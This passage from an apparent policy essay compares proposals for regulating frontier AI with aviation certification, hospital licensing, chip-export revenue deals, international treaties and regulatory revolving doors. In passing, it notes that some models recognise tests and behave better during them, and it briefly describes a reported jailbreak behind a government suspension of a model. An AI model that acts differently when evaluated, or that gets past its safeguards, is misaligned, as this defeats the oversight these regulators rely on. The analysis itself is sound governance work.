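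The advantage of being first would probably be smaller in AI than in medicine. Carpenter finds that this advantage shrinks when the regulator expects more products soon, and new AI models appear every few months. Familiarity with a company is more of a problem, because its record is a weaker guide to its next model if that model has new abilities. An agency that trusted a developer because its last three models had been safe could miss a danger in the next one.

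### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an airliner before passengers may fly in it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the work on its behalf. In 2004 the GAO reported that people outside the agency carried out more than 90 per cent of its certification activities.

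Boeing gave its 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' command. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and different parts of the FAA each received only some of the information about it. The FAA had therefore left Boeing to check MCAS without itself understanding how important the software was.

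*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee, is more damning. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS malfunctioned, and found the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

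The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected, which looks more like capture. But an FAA official who did not favour Boeing could still have made the mistake over MCAS, because she depended on Boeing to tell her which features needed her attention.

The FAA was also slow to reverse its approval. After the first crash, its staff estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them only after the second crash, two days after China did. In Carpenter's model, withdrawing a product does not restore a regulator's reputation, because it confirms that the approval was a mistake. Regulators therefore have a reason to hope a smaller correction will be enough.

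An AI agency would depend on developers at least as much. Embedded evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's delegates because they would not work for the company, but access to a developer's systems would not be enough for them to know where to look. Boeing's engineers understood how MCAS worked and could have explained it, whereas AI developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. An AI agency could therefore miss a danger even if the developer told it everything it knew.

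### Hospitals that object to new hospitals

In most American states, anyone who wants to build a hospital or buy certain equipment must get a certificate of need by showing that the community needs the project. Existing hospitals can usually object. New York passed the first of these laws in 1964, and in 1974 Congress pushed the other states to follow. At the time, insurers usually paid hospitals whatever their services cost, so lawmakers feared that hospitals would build too many beds and fill them with patients who did not need them. Congress withdrew its support in the 1980s, after changing how the government paid hospitals, but many states kept their laws.

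Certificate-of-need laws do seem to restrict supply. Thomas Stratmann and Jacob Russ found in *Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Increase Indigent Care?* (2014) that states with these laws had 99 fewer hospital beds per 100,000 people than would be expected without them. Supporters say that hospitals protected from competition can afford to treat more poor patients, but the study found no sign of this. States that keep such laws may differ from the others in ways the study could not measure.

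The evidence on quality is mixed. Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) found that older Americans were about 22 per cent more likely to die after heart bypass surgery in states without certificate-of-need laws, after adjusting for how ill they were. One likely reason is that hospitals in states with the laws had more practice. They did an average of 191 of these operations a year on older patients, compared with 104 elsewhere.

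When Pennsylvania's law ended in 1996, more hospitals started to offer heart surgery. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad found in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (2010) that this moved patients to better surgeons, with a benefit about equal to the cost of setting up the extra programmes. Restricting entry therefore did not clearly make patients better or worse off in that case, but it protected the hospitals that already offered the surgery.

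An AI agency could create the same problem if it asked whether the public needed another frontier model. Companies already selling models could always argue that it did not. Amodei's June proposal avoids this by limiting the agency to four kinds of danger. The agency could then ignore rivals' claims about demand, but it might still have to listen to their safety objections because they would know more about the technology than almost anyone else.

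The safety argument for limiting the number of AI companies is stronger than the one for limiting hospitals. An unnecessary hospital mostly wastes money, while in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, an extra company in the race could make a catastrophe more likely. But the hospital laws also had a plausible theory behind them, and after decades of data, researchers still disagree about whether the laws improved care.

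### An aviation regulator for AI

Amodei's June proposal, modeled on agencies like the FAA, would let the government block or reverse a release. Aviation is an attractive precedent because flying has become so safe. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. But aircraft are easier to certify than AI models.

| | Aircraft | Frontier AI models |
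|---|---|---|
| Danger before approval | Test pilots can fly a prototype away from cities | A model can break into outside computers during a test |
| Standards | Detailed rules, revised after decades of accidents | No agreed tests for some dangers, such as loss of control |
| Changes after approval | The maker needs permission for major design changes | Developers and customers keep adding tools and uses |
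| Time between generations | Often more than ten years | Months |
| Worst accident | Mostly harms people on board or nearby | Could harm people worldwide |
| Recall | Regulators can ground every plane | Quick if the model runs on its developer's computers, impossible once its weights are public |

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. If an AI agency took that long to approve a model, the model would be obsolete by the time it was approved. If the agency worked much faster, it would have to accept less evidence than the FAA does.

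The quality of that evidence is a bigger problem than the speed. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) studies how a regulator's approval affects buyers' confidence in a product, and assumes that approval rests on "observable, unbiased and non-anticipable experiments". AI tests often fall short of this. A developer can train a model on questions like those in the test, and some models can tell that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Official approval might then persuade customers to trust a model more than its test results justify.

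A law can also direct effort to the wrong tests. Amodei writes from experience with Anthropic's own safety policy that requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95 per cent of the work, while the requirements omit some of the biggest risks. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules, but he admits that such mistakes are much harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy.

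The FAA comparison also focuses heavily on approval, though part of aviation's safety comes from investigating accidents. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can criticise the FAA because it played no part in approving the plane. Amodei's June proposal would require developers to report serious incidents promptly, but it does not include an independent investigator. If the agency that approved a model also investigated its failures, it would have the same reason to play them down as the FAA had after the first MAX crash.

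Amodei gives the FAA as an example of a government agency that does its own evaluations, although in practice it delegates most of the work. The authorised private testers he suggests as an alternative would at least be separate from the developers, unlike Boeing's delegates. The government would still need enough expertise of its own to notice what the testers missed, which the FAA lacked with MCAS.

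The drug and aviation records make a stronger case for a power to stop dangerous tests and recall models than for a certificate that a model is safe. A regulator can stop a test because agents have broken into another company's computers, without first predicting everything else the model might do. To certify the model as safe, the regulator would have to make that prediction using tests that may not work. Amodei's November plan moves toward a power to intervene earlier by covering training and internal use as well as release. That makes it closer to the 1962 drug law than to his original comparison with aircraft.

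## When officials or states profit from granting permission

An official who can stop a dangerous model can also ask for something in return for letting it through. The lawyer and economist Fred McChesney thought that officials often act first, whereas in the usual account of regulatory capture they respond to companies that approach them.

### Paying to be left alone

Stigler and his followers in the Chicago School studied the rents that governments create for industries. They saw creating rents as the function of regulation, according to Sidak's *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*. McChesney pointed out in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) that politicians can also extract rents by threatening income a company already has, because the company will pay up to its expected loss to remove the threat. The Independent Institute's review of his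 later book, *Money for Nothing*, notes that he wanted to supplement the older theory, which treated officials as passive brokers.

McChesney gives the example of a rule on used cars. In the 1970s Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to write rules for used-car dealers, and the agency decided that dealers must disclose known defects. The dealers lobbied Congress and gave money to its members, who vetoed the rule in 1982. McChesney thought the members had collected contributions for undoing a regulation that Congress itself had set in motion. But they may also have changed their minds once they saw what the rule would cost.

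Officials can demand the most from a company after it has spent money it cannot get back. Suppose a developer can train a model for $300 million and earn $500 million from it. If an official threatens to block the project before training starts, she can demand at most $200 million, because the developer would rather drop the project than pay more. After training, she can demand almost $500 million. An official who can block finished models can therefore demand more than one who can block only training runs. But a developer that foresees a demand above $200 million will not train the model.

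The taxi town shows how rent extraction differs from capture and from a tax. If the drivers persuade the board to refuse new licences, they have captured it and grow richer. If the mayor threatens to double the number of licences unless the drivers fund his campaign, he is extracting their rent, and they pay only to keep what they already had. A fee of $1,000 a year is an ordinary tax if a published law sets it, every driver pays it and the mayor cannot waive it for a friend.

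### A share of chip sales to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia, the leading supplier, designed a weaker chip called the H20 to comply, but the Trump administration halted sales of that chip too in April 2025. Freifeld reports in *US to take cut of Nvidia, AMD chip sales to China* that Nvidia and its rival AMD later agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales, and that the Commerce Department began issuing licences that August.

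In OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025), Trump recalls telling Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release". He says he asked for 20 per cent and Huang negotiated him down to 15.

This comes close to selling relief from a costly measure, which is one form of rent extraction, but it does not fully match McChesney's pattern. Huang had asked for the relief, and there is no evidence that officials halted sales in April in order to charge for resuming them. The money was also meant for the government, not for Trump or his campaign, though a president can win political credit for raising revenue.

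The payment did not reduce the danger that was supposed to justify the restriction. If the H20 could help China's army, it could do so whether or not Washington took a share. If the chip was "obsolete", as Trump said, there was little reason to ban it. A charge can make sense as a price for harm, like the $20 tax in the earlier example of a market for AI work. But Trump described setting the rate by bargaining, not by estimating the harm.

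The legal basis was also weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licence applications. Fortune (2025) quoted Nvidia's finance chief as saying in late August that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

The government found a firmer basis for taking a share of sales of the more powerful H200. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) explains that the government collects this share through a tariff. The chips come from Taiwan, and Nvidia pays the tariff when it brings them into the United States before selling them in China. Nvidia has to bring them through the United States because its licence requires a security inspection there.

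TechSpot reports that the legal authority for the tariff is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs for national security reasons. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so in practice the tariff works much like an export tax.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the government's share | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| Size of the share | 15 per cent of revenue from China | 25 per cent tariff |
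| Legal basis | No published regulation by late August 2025 | Section 232, from January 2026 |
| Reported sales under licence | About $60 million | Up to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Most the share could have raised on those sales | $9 million | $600 million |
| Position in late November 2026 | US still permits sales, but Nvidia is not shipping | US still permits sales, but Nvidia is not shipping |

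The last two money figures are upper limits, not amounts actually received, because the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including both of these, and customs officials may value a chip below its sale price.

The H200 arrangement is more like an ordinary tax, because the government published the rate and applied it to AMD's comparable chip too. It also published conditions for a licence, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists: exports must not reduce supplies to American customers or exceed half the quantity shipped to them, Chinese buyers need screening procedures, and an outside laboratory must test the chips. But officials still decide each application. They must refuse a licence if the conditions aren't met, but they don't have to grant one if they are.

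The government's stated reasons were mostly economic. Trump said the 25 per cent share would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Huang had long warned that a ban would help Chinese chip makers.

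Saif Khan, a White House technology official under President Biden, objected that the rule would let China buy about two million advanced chips, as much computing power as a typical American AI company has. Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report on the rule, also mentions Chinese orders for more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each. Those orders would have been worth $54 billion, a quarter of which is $13.5 billion.

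The actual trade was far smaller, because imports also need Beijing's permission. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s. Washington had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing wants its technology companies to buy Chinese processors. It takes no share of Nvidia's sales, but each refusal creates a rent for Huawei and other Chinese chip makers.

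On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Huang, the loudest advocate of the trade, had lost his job the week before. The government had also tightened its rules on 16 November, aiming to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely through data centres abroad, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

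A government that earns 25 cents on each dollar of sales has a reason to approve more sales than it should. The November rule suggests that the government has not put revenue ahead of security, although it may have earned nothing from the remote use that the rule restricts.

This arrangement could spread to other industries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the 15 per cent deal a "beta test" and asked, "why not expand it?" An AI developer would be a tempting target, since 15 per cent of Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would have been $2.55 billion. A government that depended on such a share would lose revenue if it blocked a model, but could profit from threatening to block one.

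### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order cited national security and relied on export controls, which can treat showing restricted technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

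Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In The Tech Portal's *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* also reports Anthropic's complaint that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

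This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have had evidence it did not want to share. But there were no published criteria for how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials could withdraw a model. Export rules also allow the department to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. A developer could not have known what would trigger the order or what would end it once it was issued.

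Such an order would be a powerful tool for rent extraction because Anthropic had already paid to train the models when officials issued it. Nobody has shown that officials used it that way. They ended the restriction within weeks, after private negotiations, and nobody has reported a payment or a political favour. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release that month, which makes it less likely that officials were simply punishing Anthropic.

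### The dispute over military use

People suspected punishment because Anthropic had already clashed with the government over surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026) mentions this dispute. Early in 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

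A government may refuse to buy a product on terms it dislikes, and the Trump administration had a serious argument that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to go further and label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which could make the company lose business with other defence contractors. In late February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth applied the label.

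This dispute is the year's closest match to McChesney's pattern because it began with an official's threat, but he wanted a policy concession rather than money. A president who could also stop Anthropic from training new models could have made a much stronger threat.

Published criteria did exist in this case, and although they didn't stop Hegseth, they gave a court a standard for judging his decision. One of the laws on supply chains defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which is hard to reconcile with a disagreement over contract terms. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

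### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September puts little pressure on anyone. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of the board in charge.

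Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will develop standards together, and these may later become law.

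On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* reports that its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The force's stated purpose is to keep America leading the world in AI, so Clayton has more reason to speed developers up than to slow them down.

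The accord's published terms describe what companies should do but do not limit what the president may do to a company, whether or not it follows them. The accord would not have prevented the June order against Fable 5. It therefore creates no new power to sell permission, but it leaves the existing informal power in place.

### Would a shared limit protect an American monopoly?

Any limit that binds several countries raises the same suspicion between governments that licensing raises between companies. The *Global Times* accused Washington of using pacing to preserve an American monopoly. The accusation has some logic, because an equal limit on two countries would preserve the leader's advantage. If the leader also restricts the follower's access to chips, as Amodei recommends, the gap will grow.

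In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then share the benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support. He meant this to protect democracy, but it would also let a few states demand political concessions from others in return for access.

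Americans who favour pacing reply first that China could sign an agreement and secretly ignore it. This is a real problem, though it applies to both sides. Inspectors could find a huge data centre by its buildings and electricity use, but they would need to watch researchers at work to tell whether a country was observing a waiting period. The employees who signed the July statement acknowledged this difficulty when they asked for help developing the tools for a slowdown.

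The second reply is that an authoritarian government with the best AI could make its rule permanent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warned of mass surveillance, automated propaganda and swarms of armed drones, and named the Chinese Communist Party as his main concern. He added that democracies and AI companies could abuse the technology too. This is a good reason not to want China ahead, but it doesn't refute the charge of monopoly, because it is an argument that an American lead would be safer.

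The chip sales weaken the American position further. The US government says it restricts chip exports for security, yet it allowed some sales in return for 15 and later 25 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials can reasonably ask whether it would also sell exemptions from a limit on AI progress.

A similar disagreement ended the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, because until then the United States would be the only country with them. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. An AI agreement would need terms covering what the leading country gives up and when.

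### International bodies

Proposals for an international AI body range from inspectors to a single world laboratory. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's leaders, suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA has no troops, but it can report violations to the United Nations Security Council, where five states hold a veto.

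The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, published a stricter draft treaty in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs, about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models, and move most AI chips into monitored buildings. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, makes the most centralised proposal, in which only one international laboratory would be allowed to develop advanced AI.

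Inspectors could mislead governments or overlook a friend's violation, while a body that controlled the chips could decide which countries had the means to develop AI at all.

### The danger of a worldwide enforcer

Critics of a worldwide limit on computing power argue that it could lead to permanent tyranny. To work, the limit would need an enforcer that could find and stop violators everywhere, and that enforcer could exempt itself or its friends. Computing power is so valuable that those exempted would gain a decisive advantage, and nobody could then remove them. The critics say this outcome might be worse than the AI disasters the limit was supposed to prevent.

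For now, the enforcer might not need to watch every computer, because a single Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips and leading models need enormous data centres. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods make each calculation 2.8 times as useful every year. If that continues, after three years a developer would need only about one twenty-second of the computation for the same result. The enforcer would have to watch ever smaller computers or restrict research as well.

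A system could also be designed so that its enforcer can't make exceptions. In a January 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed AI chips that would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so the bodies could stop all of them or none. This would remove most of the opportunity to sell permission. The proposal's weak point is that a manufacturer could secretly build chips that ignore the signatures.

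People who want a worldwide limit because AI could soon improve itself have to accept that an exemption would be extremely powerful. Some people doubt that an exemption would be worth much. If extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains, as it does in Gundlach and colleagues' model, a country that cheated would get only slightly better AI. But someone who believes this has little reason to want a worldwide limit.

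Whether anyone could remove a corrupt enforcer depends on who else has power. If the United States and China enforced the limit together, each would keep its own army and could withdraw from the agreement. They might then check each other, or share the privilege at everyone else's expense. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives reason to worry about the second outcome. It recognises five nuclear states and commits them to negotiate disarmament, but more than fifty years after it took effect, all five still have nuclear weapons.

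The last step, that tyranny would be the greater danger, requires comparing how likely and how bad each outcome is. As an invented example, suppose a limit cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but brings a 5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. The limit is then worth having unless tyranny would be more than 1.6 times as bad as the catastrophe. If the chance of tyranny is 10 per cent, that threshold falls to 0.8.

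The comparison must also include the tyranny that could arise without any limits. A company or government that won an unrestricted race might hold the same power as a corrupt treaty enforcer. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against particular designs, such as a single laboratory with no rivals, than against all international control. It is weakest against narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, which would not require anyone to control the world's computers.

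## Institutions that must compete for scarce experts

Anyone who controls the pace of AI, from a company to an international inspectorate, needs people who can tell how dangerous a new model is. Few people can do this, and frontier developers pay them far more than governments do. An agency without such experts would have to rely on developers' own claims about what their models can do. Experts who did join an agency would know that they might later work for a developer.

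### What governments can offer

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government. Its September 2026 job advert, *Misuse Red Team*, offers researchers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top level, a technical allowance makes up almost half of this, and the institute adds about £21,600 a year in pension contributions. The maximum was also £145,000 in 2025, according to IT Jobs Watch's copy of an older advert, *Research Scientist*, so inflation has since reduced its value.

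The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and the government promoted her to vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it. The estimate assumes a typical technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, which comes to about $350,000 a year with overheads. CAISI has about $15 million a year, which would pay for about 43 such people if it spent nothing on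 computing or anything else.

Companies can offer much more. Researchers with competing offers have obtained pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*. Someone earning $195,200 would need more than 500 years to make $100 million. Only the most sought-after researchers get such offers, but they are also the people an agency would most like to hire.

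METR, the non-profit that studied Anthropic's progress, does not have to follow civil service pay scales. But a non-profit has no shares to give its staff, and shares can make up much of the pay a company offers.

Governments also hire slowly. Specialists in this field expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which enforces fair hiring in the British civil service, has let the AI Security Institute fill some posts without open competition. Security vetting also narrows the choice of candidates. The institute warns that some clearances usually require two years of recent residence in Britain and that the highest usually requires ten.

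CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Collin Burns lost the job in the spring after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which higher pay would not have prevented. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who already ran NIST, then became acting director.

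### Two predictions about the next job

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. Officials who hope for a job in industry may be lenient to please a future employer, or strict to demonstrate skills that companies will pay for.

Suppose an official earns $200,000 a year and could earn $800,000 at a developer. She finds a flaw that would delay the developer's next model. If developers prefer to hire officials who have been helpful, reporting the flaw might cut her chance of a job from 30 to 20 per cent, which would cost her $60,000 a year on average. If they prefer officials who are good at finding flaws, reporting it might instead raise her chance to 40 per cent, and she would gain the same amount on average.

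The pay gap makes both effects larger. If the developer paid only $500,000, the same change in her chances would be worth $30,000. A wide gap is therefore a reason to worry about the revolving door, but we can't predict from it which way officials will lean.

### Lawyers, bank regulators and patent examiners

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two predictions on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of them left for private law firms, which may defend companies against the SEC.

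Companies settled 93 per cent of the cases, so counting victories would have revealed little. The researchers looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether he charged the chief executive personally.

The lawyers who left for private firms had not been more lenient on average, and those who joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a firm with a typical amount of SEC work, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had ended in 28 per cent more in damages. They were also 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. The researchers found no such pattern among lawyers who joined other firms, which suggests that the link isn't simply due to better lawyers winning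 both tougher outcomes and better jobs.

The results were less reassuring where lawyers' contacts were probably worth more. On some measures, those who left for specialist firms had been softer if they worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC lawyers.

The study also covers only what happens after the SEC files charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have dropped a case before then, and the SEC does not release data on such cases. An AI official could do a similar favour by not running a test that a model would fail.

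Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 34,000 online CVs to study American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when their agencies took more severe measures, such as suspending a bank's deposit insurance. If regulators earned jobs by going easy on banks, fewer should have left at those times.

This does not prove that banks hired the strictest regulators, because a bank in trouble might hire anyone who can explain what the agency wants. Lucca and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a study by Agarwal and others, in which state regulators who gave banks harsher ratings were more likely to move to the private sector.

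Even if regulators become stricter to improve their job prospects, the public may not benefit. Lucca and colleagues suggest that officials may favour complicated rules because they can later sell their knowledge of them. An AI official could similarly design a test so complicated that every developer would need to hire someone with her expertise to pass it.

The study of bank regulators also shows how hard it is to keep good people. The best-educated regulators left soonest. Of those who started in 1988, about 88 per cent stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later.

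Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found clearer evidence of favours in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), which studied American patent examiners. Some examiners, who decide whether inventions deserve patents, later join law firms that file applications. These examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and also to other firms they might have joined. Later patents cited the extra patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

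These findings don't necessarily conflict, because deHaan and colleagues mostly measured how tough lawyers were in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how examiners treated particular firms. An official can build a reputation for toughness and still be lenient with the one company she wants to join. Timing may matter too. Lucca and colleagues mention an older study, which found that Federal Communications Commission members who later worked in the industry voted more in its favour during their last year in office.

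None of this settles the question even for finance. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

### Which prediction fits AI

| Condition | Officials are more likely to be lenient if | Officials are more likely to be strict if | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What employers want | They need a friend in the agency | They need technical skill | Mostly skill, while agencies mainly test and advise |
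| Who sees the official's work | Only the company she judges | Many possible employers | Varies by agency |
| Number of employers | A few | Many | A few |
| Who makes the decision | She makes it alone | Others review it, or a court does | Depends on the law |

Today's testers have good reason to be strict, because a researcher who breaks a safeguard that a developer thought was secure has shown the developer the skill it needs. AISI's red team, for example, attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses and shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

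That could change if an agency gained the power to block models. A developer facing a 90-day hold might value a former official's contacts more than her technical skill, as the law firms in Washington perhaps did. Good behaviour by testers who cannot block a model is therefore weak evidence of how officials with licensing power would behave.

Publishing evaluation results would help institutions compete for experts. In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. If results stay secret, the only potential employer that knows how good a tester is may be the developer whose model failed, and that developer may also resent her most.

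Because there are so few developers, officials could be pushed toward either leniency or strictness. An official who offends one developer loses a large part of her job market, but its rivals may admire her for it. If she hopes to work for one of those rivals, she might be too strict with its competitors, which would help it as much as leniency toward it would.

Career hopes may also shape officials' outlook even when they have no particular job in mind. None of the SEC enforcement lawyers whom a ProMarket author identified in 2015 left to sue companies on behalf of shareholders. The article suggests that cultural capture may be the reason. If AI evaluators often left for developers but never for the groups that challenge those developers, that would raise a similar concern.

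### Recruitment as a reason to race

Developers compete for the same experts, and a safety-minded company may conclude that it has to go fast to attract them. Researchers want to work on the best models, and some safety problems appear only in those models. A company that fell behind might lose its researchers and then its influence over the industry. But this argument could justify almost any acceleration by a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals.

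Amodei describes an opposing force, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

Suppose a safety practice costs a company $20 million a year but attracts ten researchers, each worth $3 million a year more to the company than whoever it would otherwise have hired. The company gains a net $10 million a year. Its rival, losing good candidates, copies the practice. The first company then loses its advantage, but neither company can drop the practice without losing recruits.

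This force has limits. In the same example, a delay that cost $500 million would pay for itself only if it attracted 167 such researchers. The practice also attracts recruits only if they can see it. They can probably judge it better than most customers because they understand the technology, but a company might not show outsiders how it runs its internal tests.

There is some evidence that values affect where researchers work. In early 2026, after OpenAI agreed to let the Defense Department use its models in classified settings, Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw its robotics hardware, resigned over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left OpenAI for Anthropic and praised its values, but he also praised its talent and said he wanted to return to hands-on research.

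Amodei's own evidence is harder to check because he doesn't identify the practices or say which companies adopted them. A company can also become interested in a practice without funding it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

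Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic, by building ever more capable models, draws other companies into a race for capability as well as a race for safety. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety race justifies the capability race. He also points out that a company can set an example without having the most capable models.

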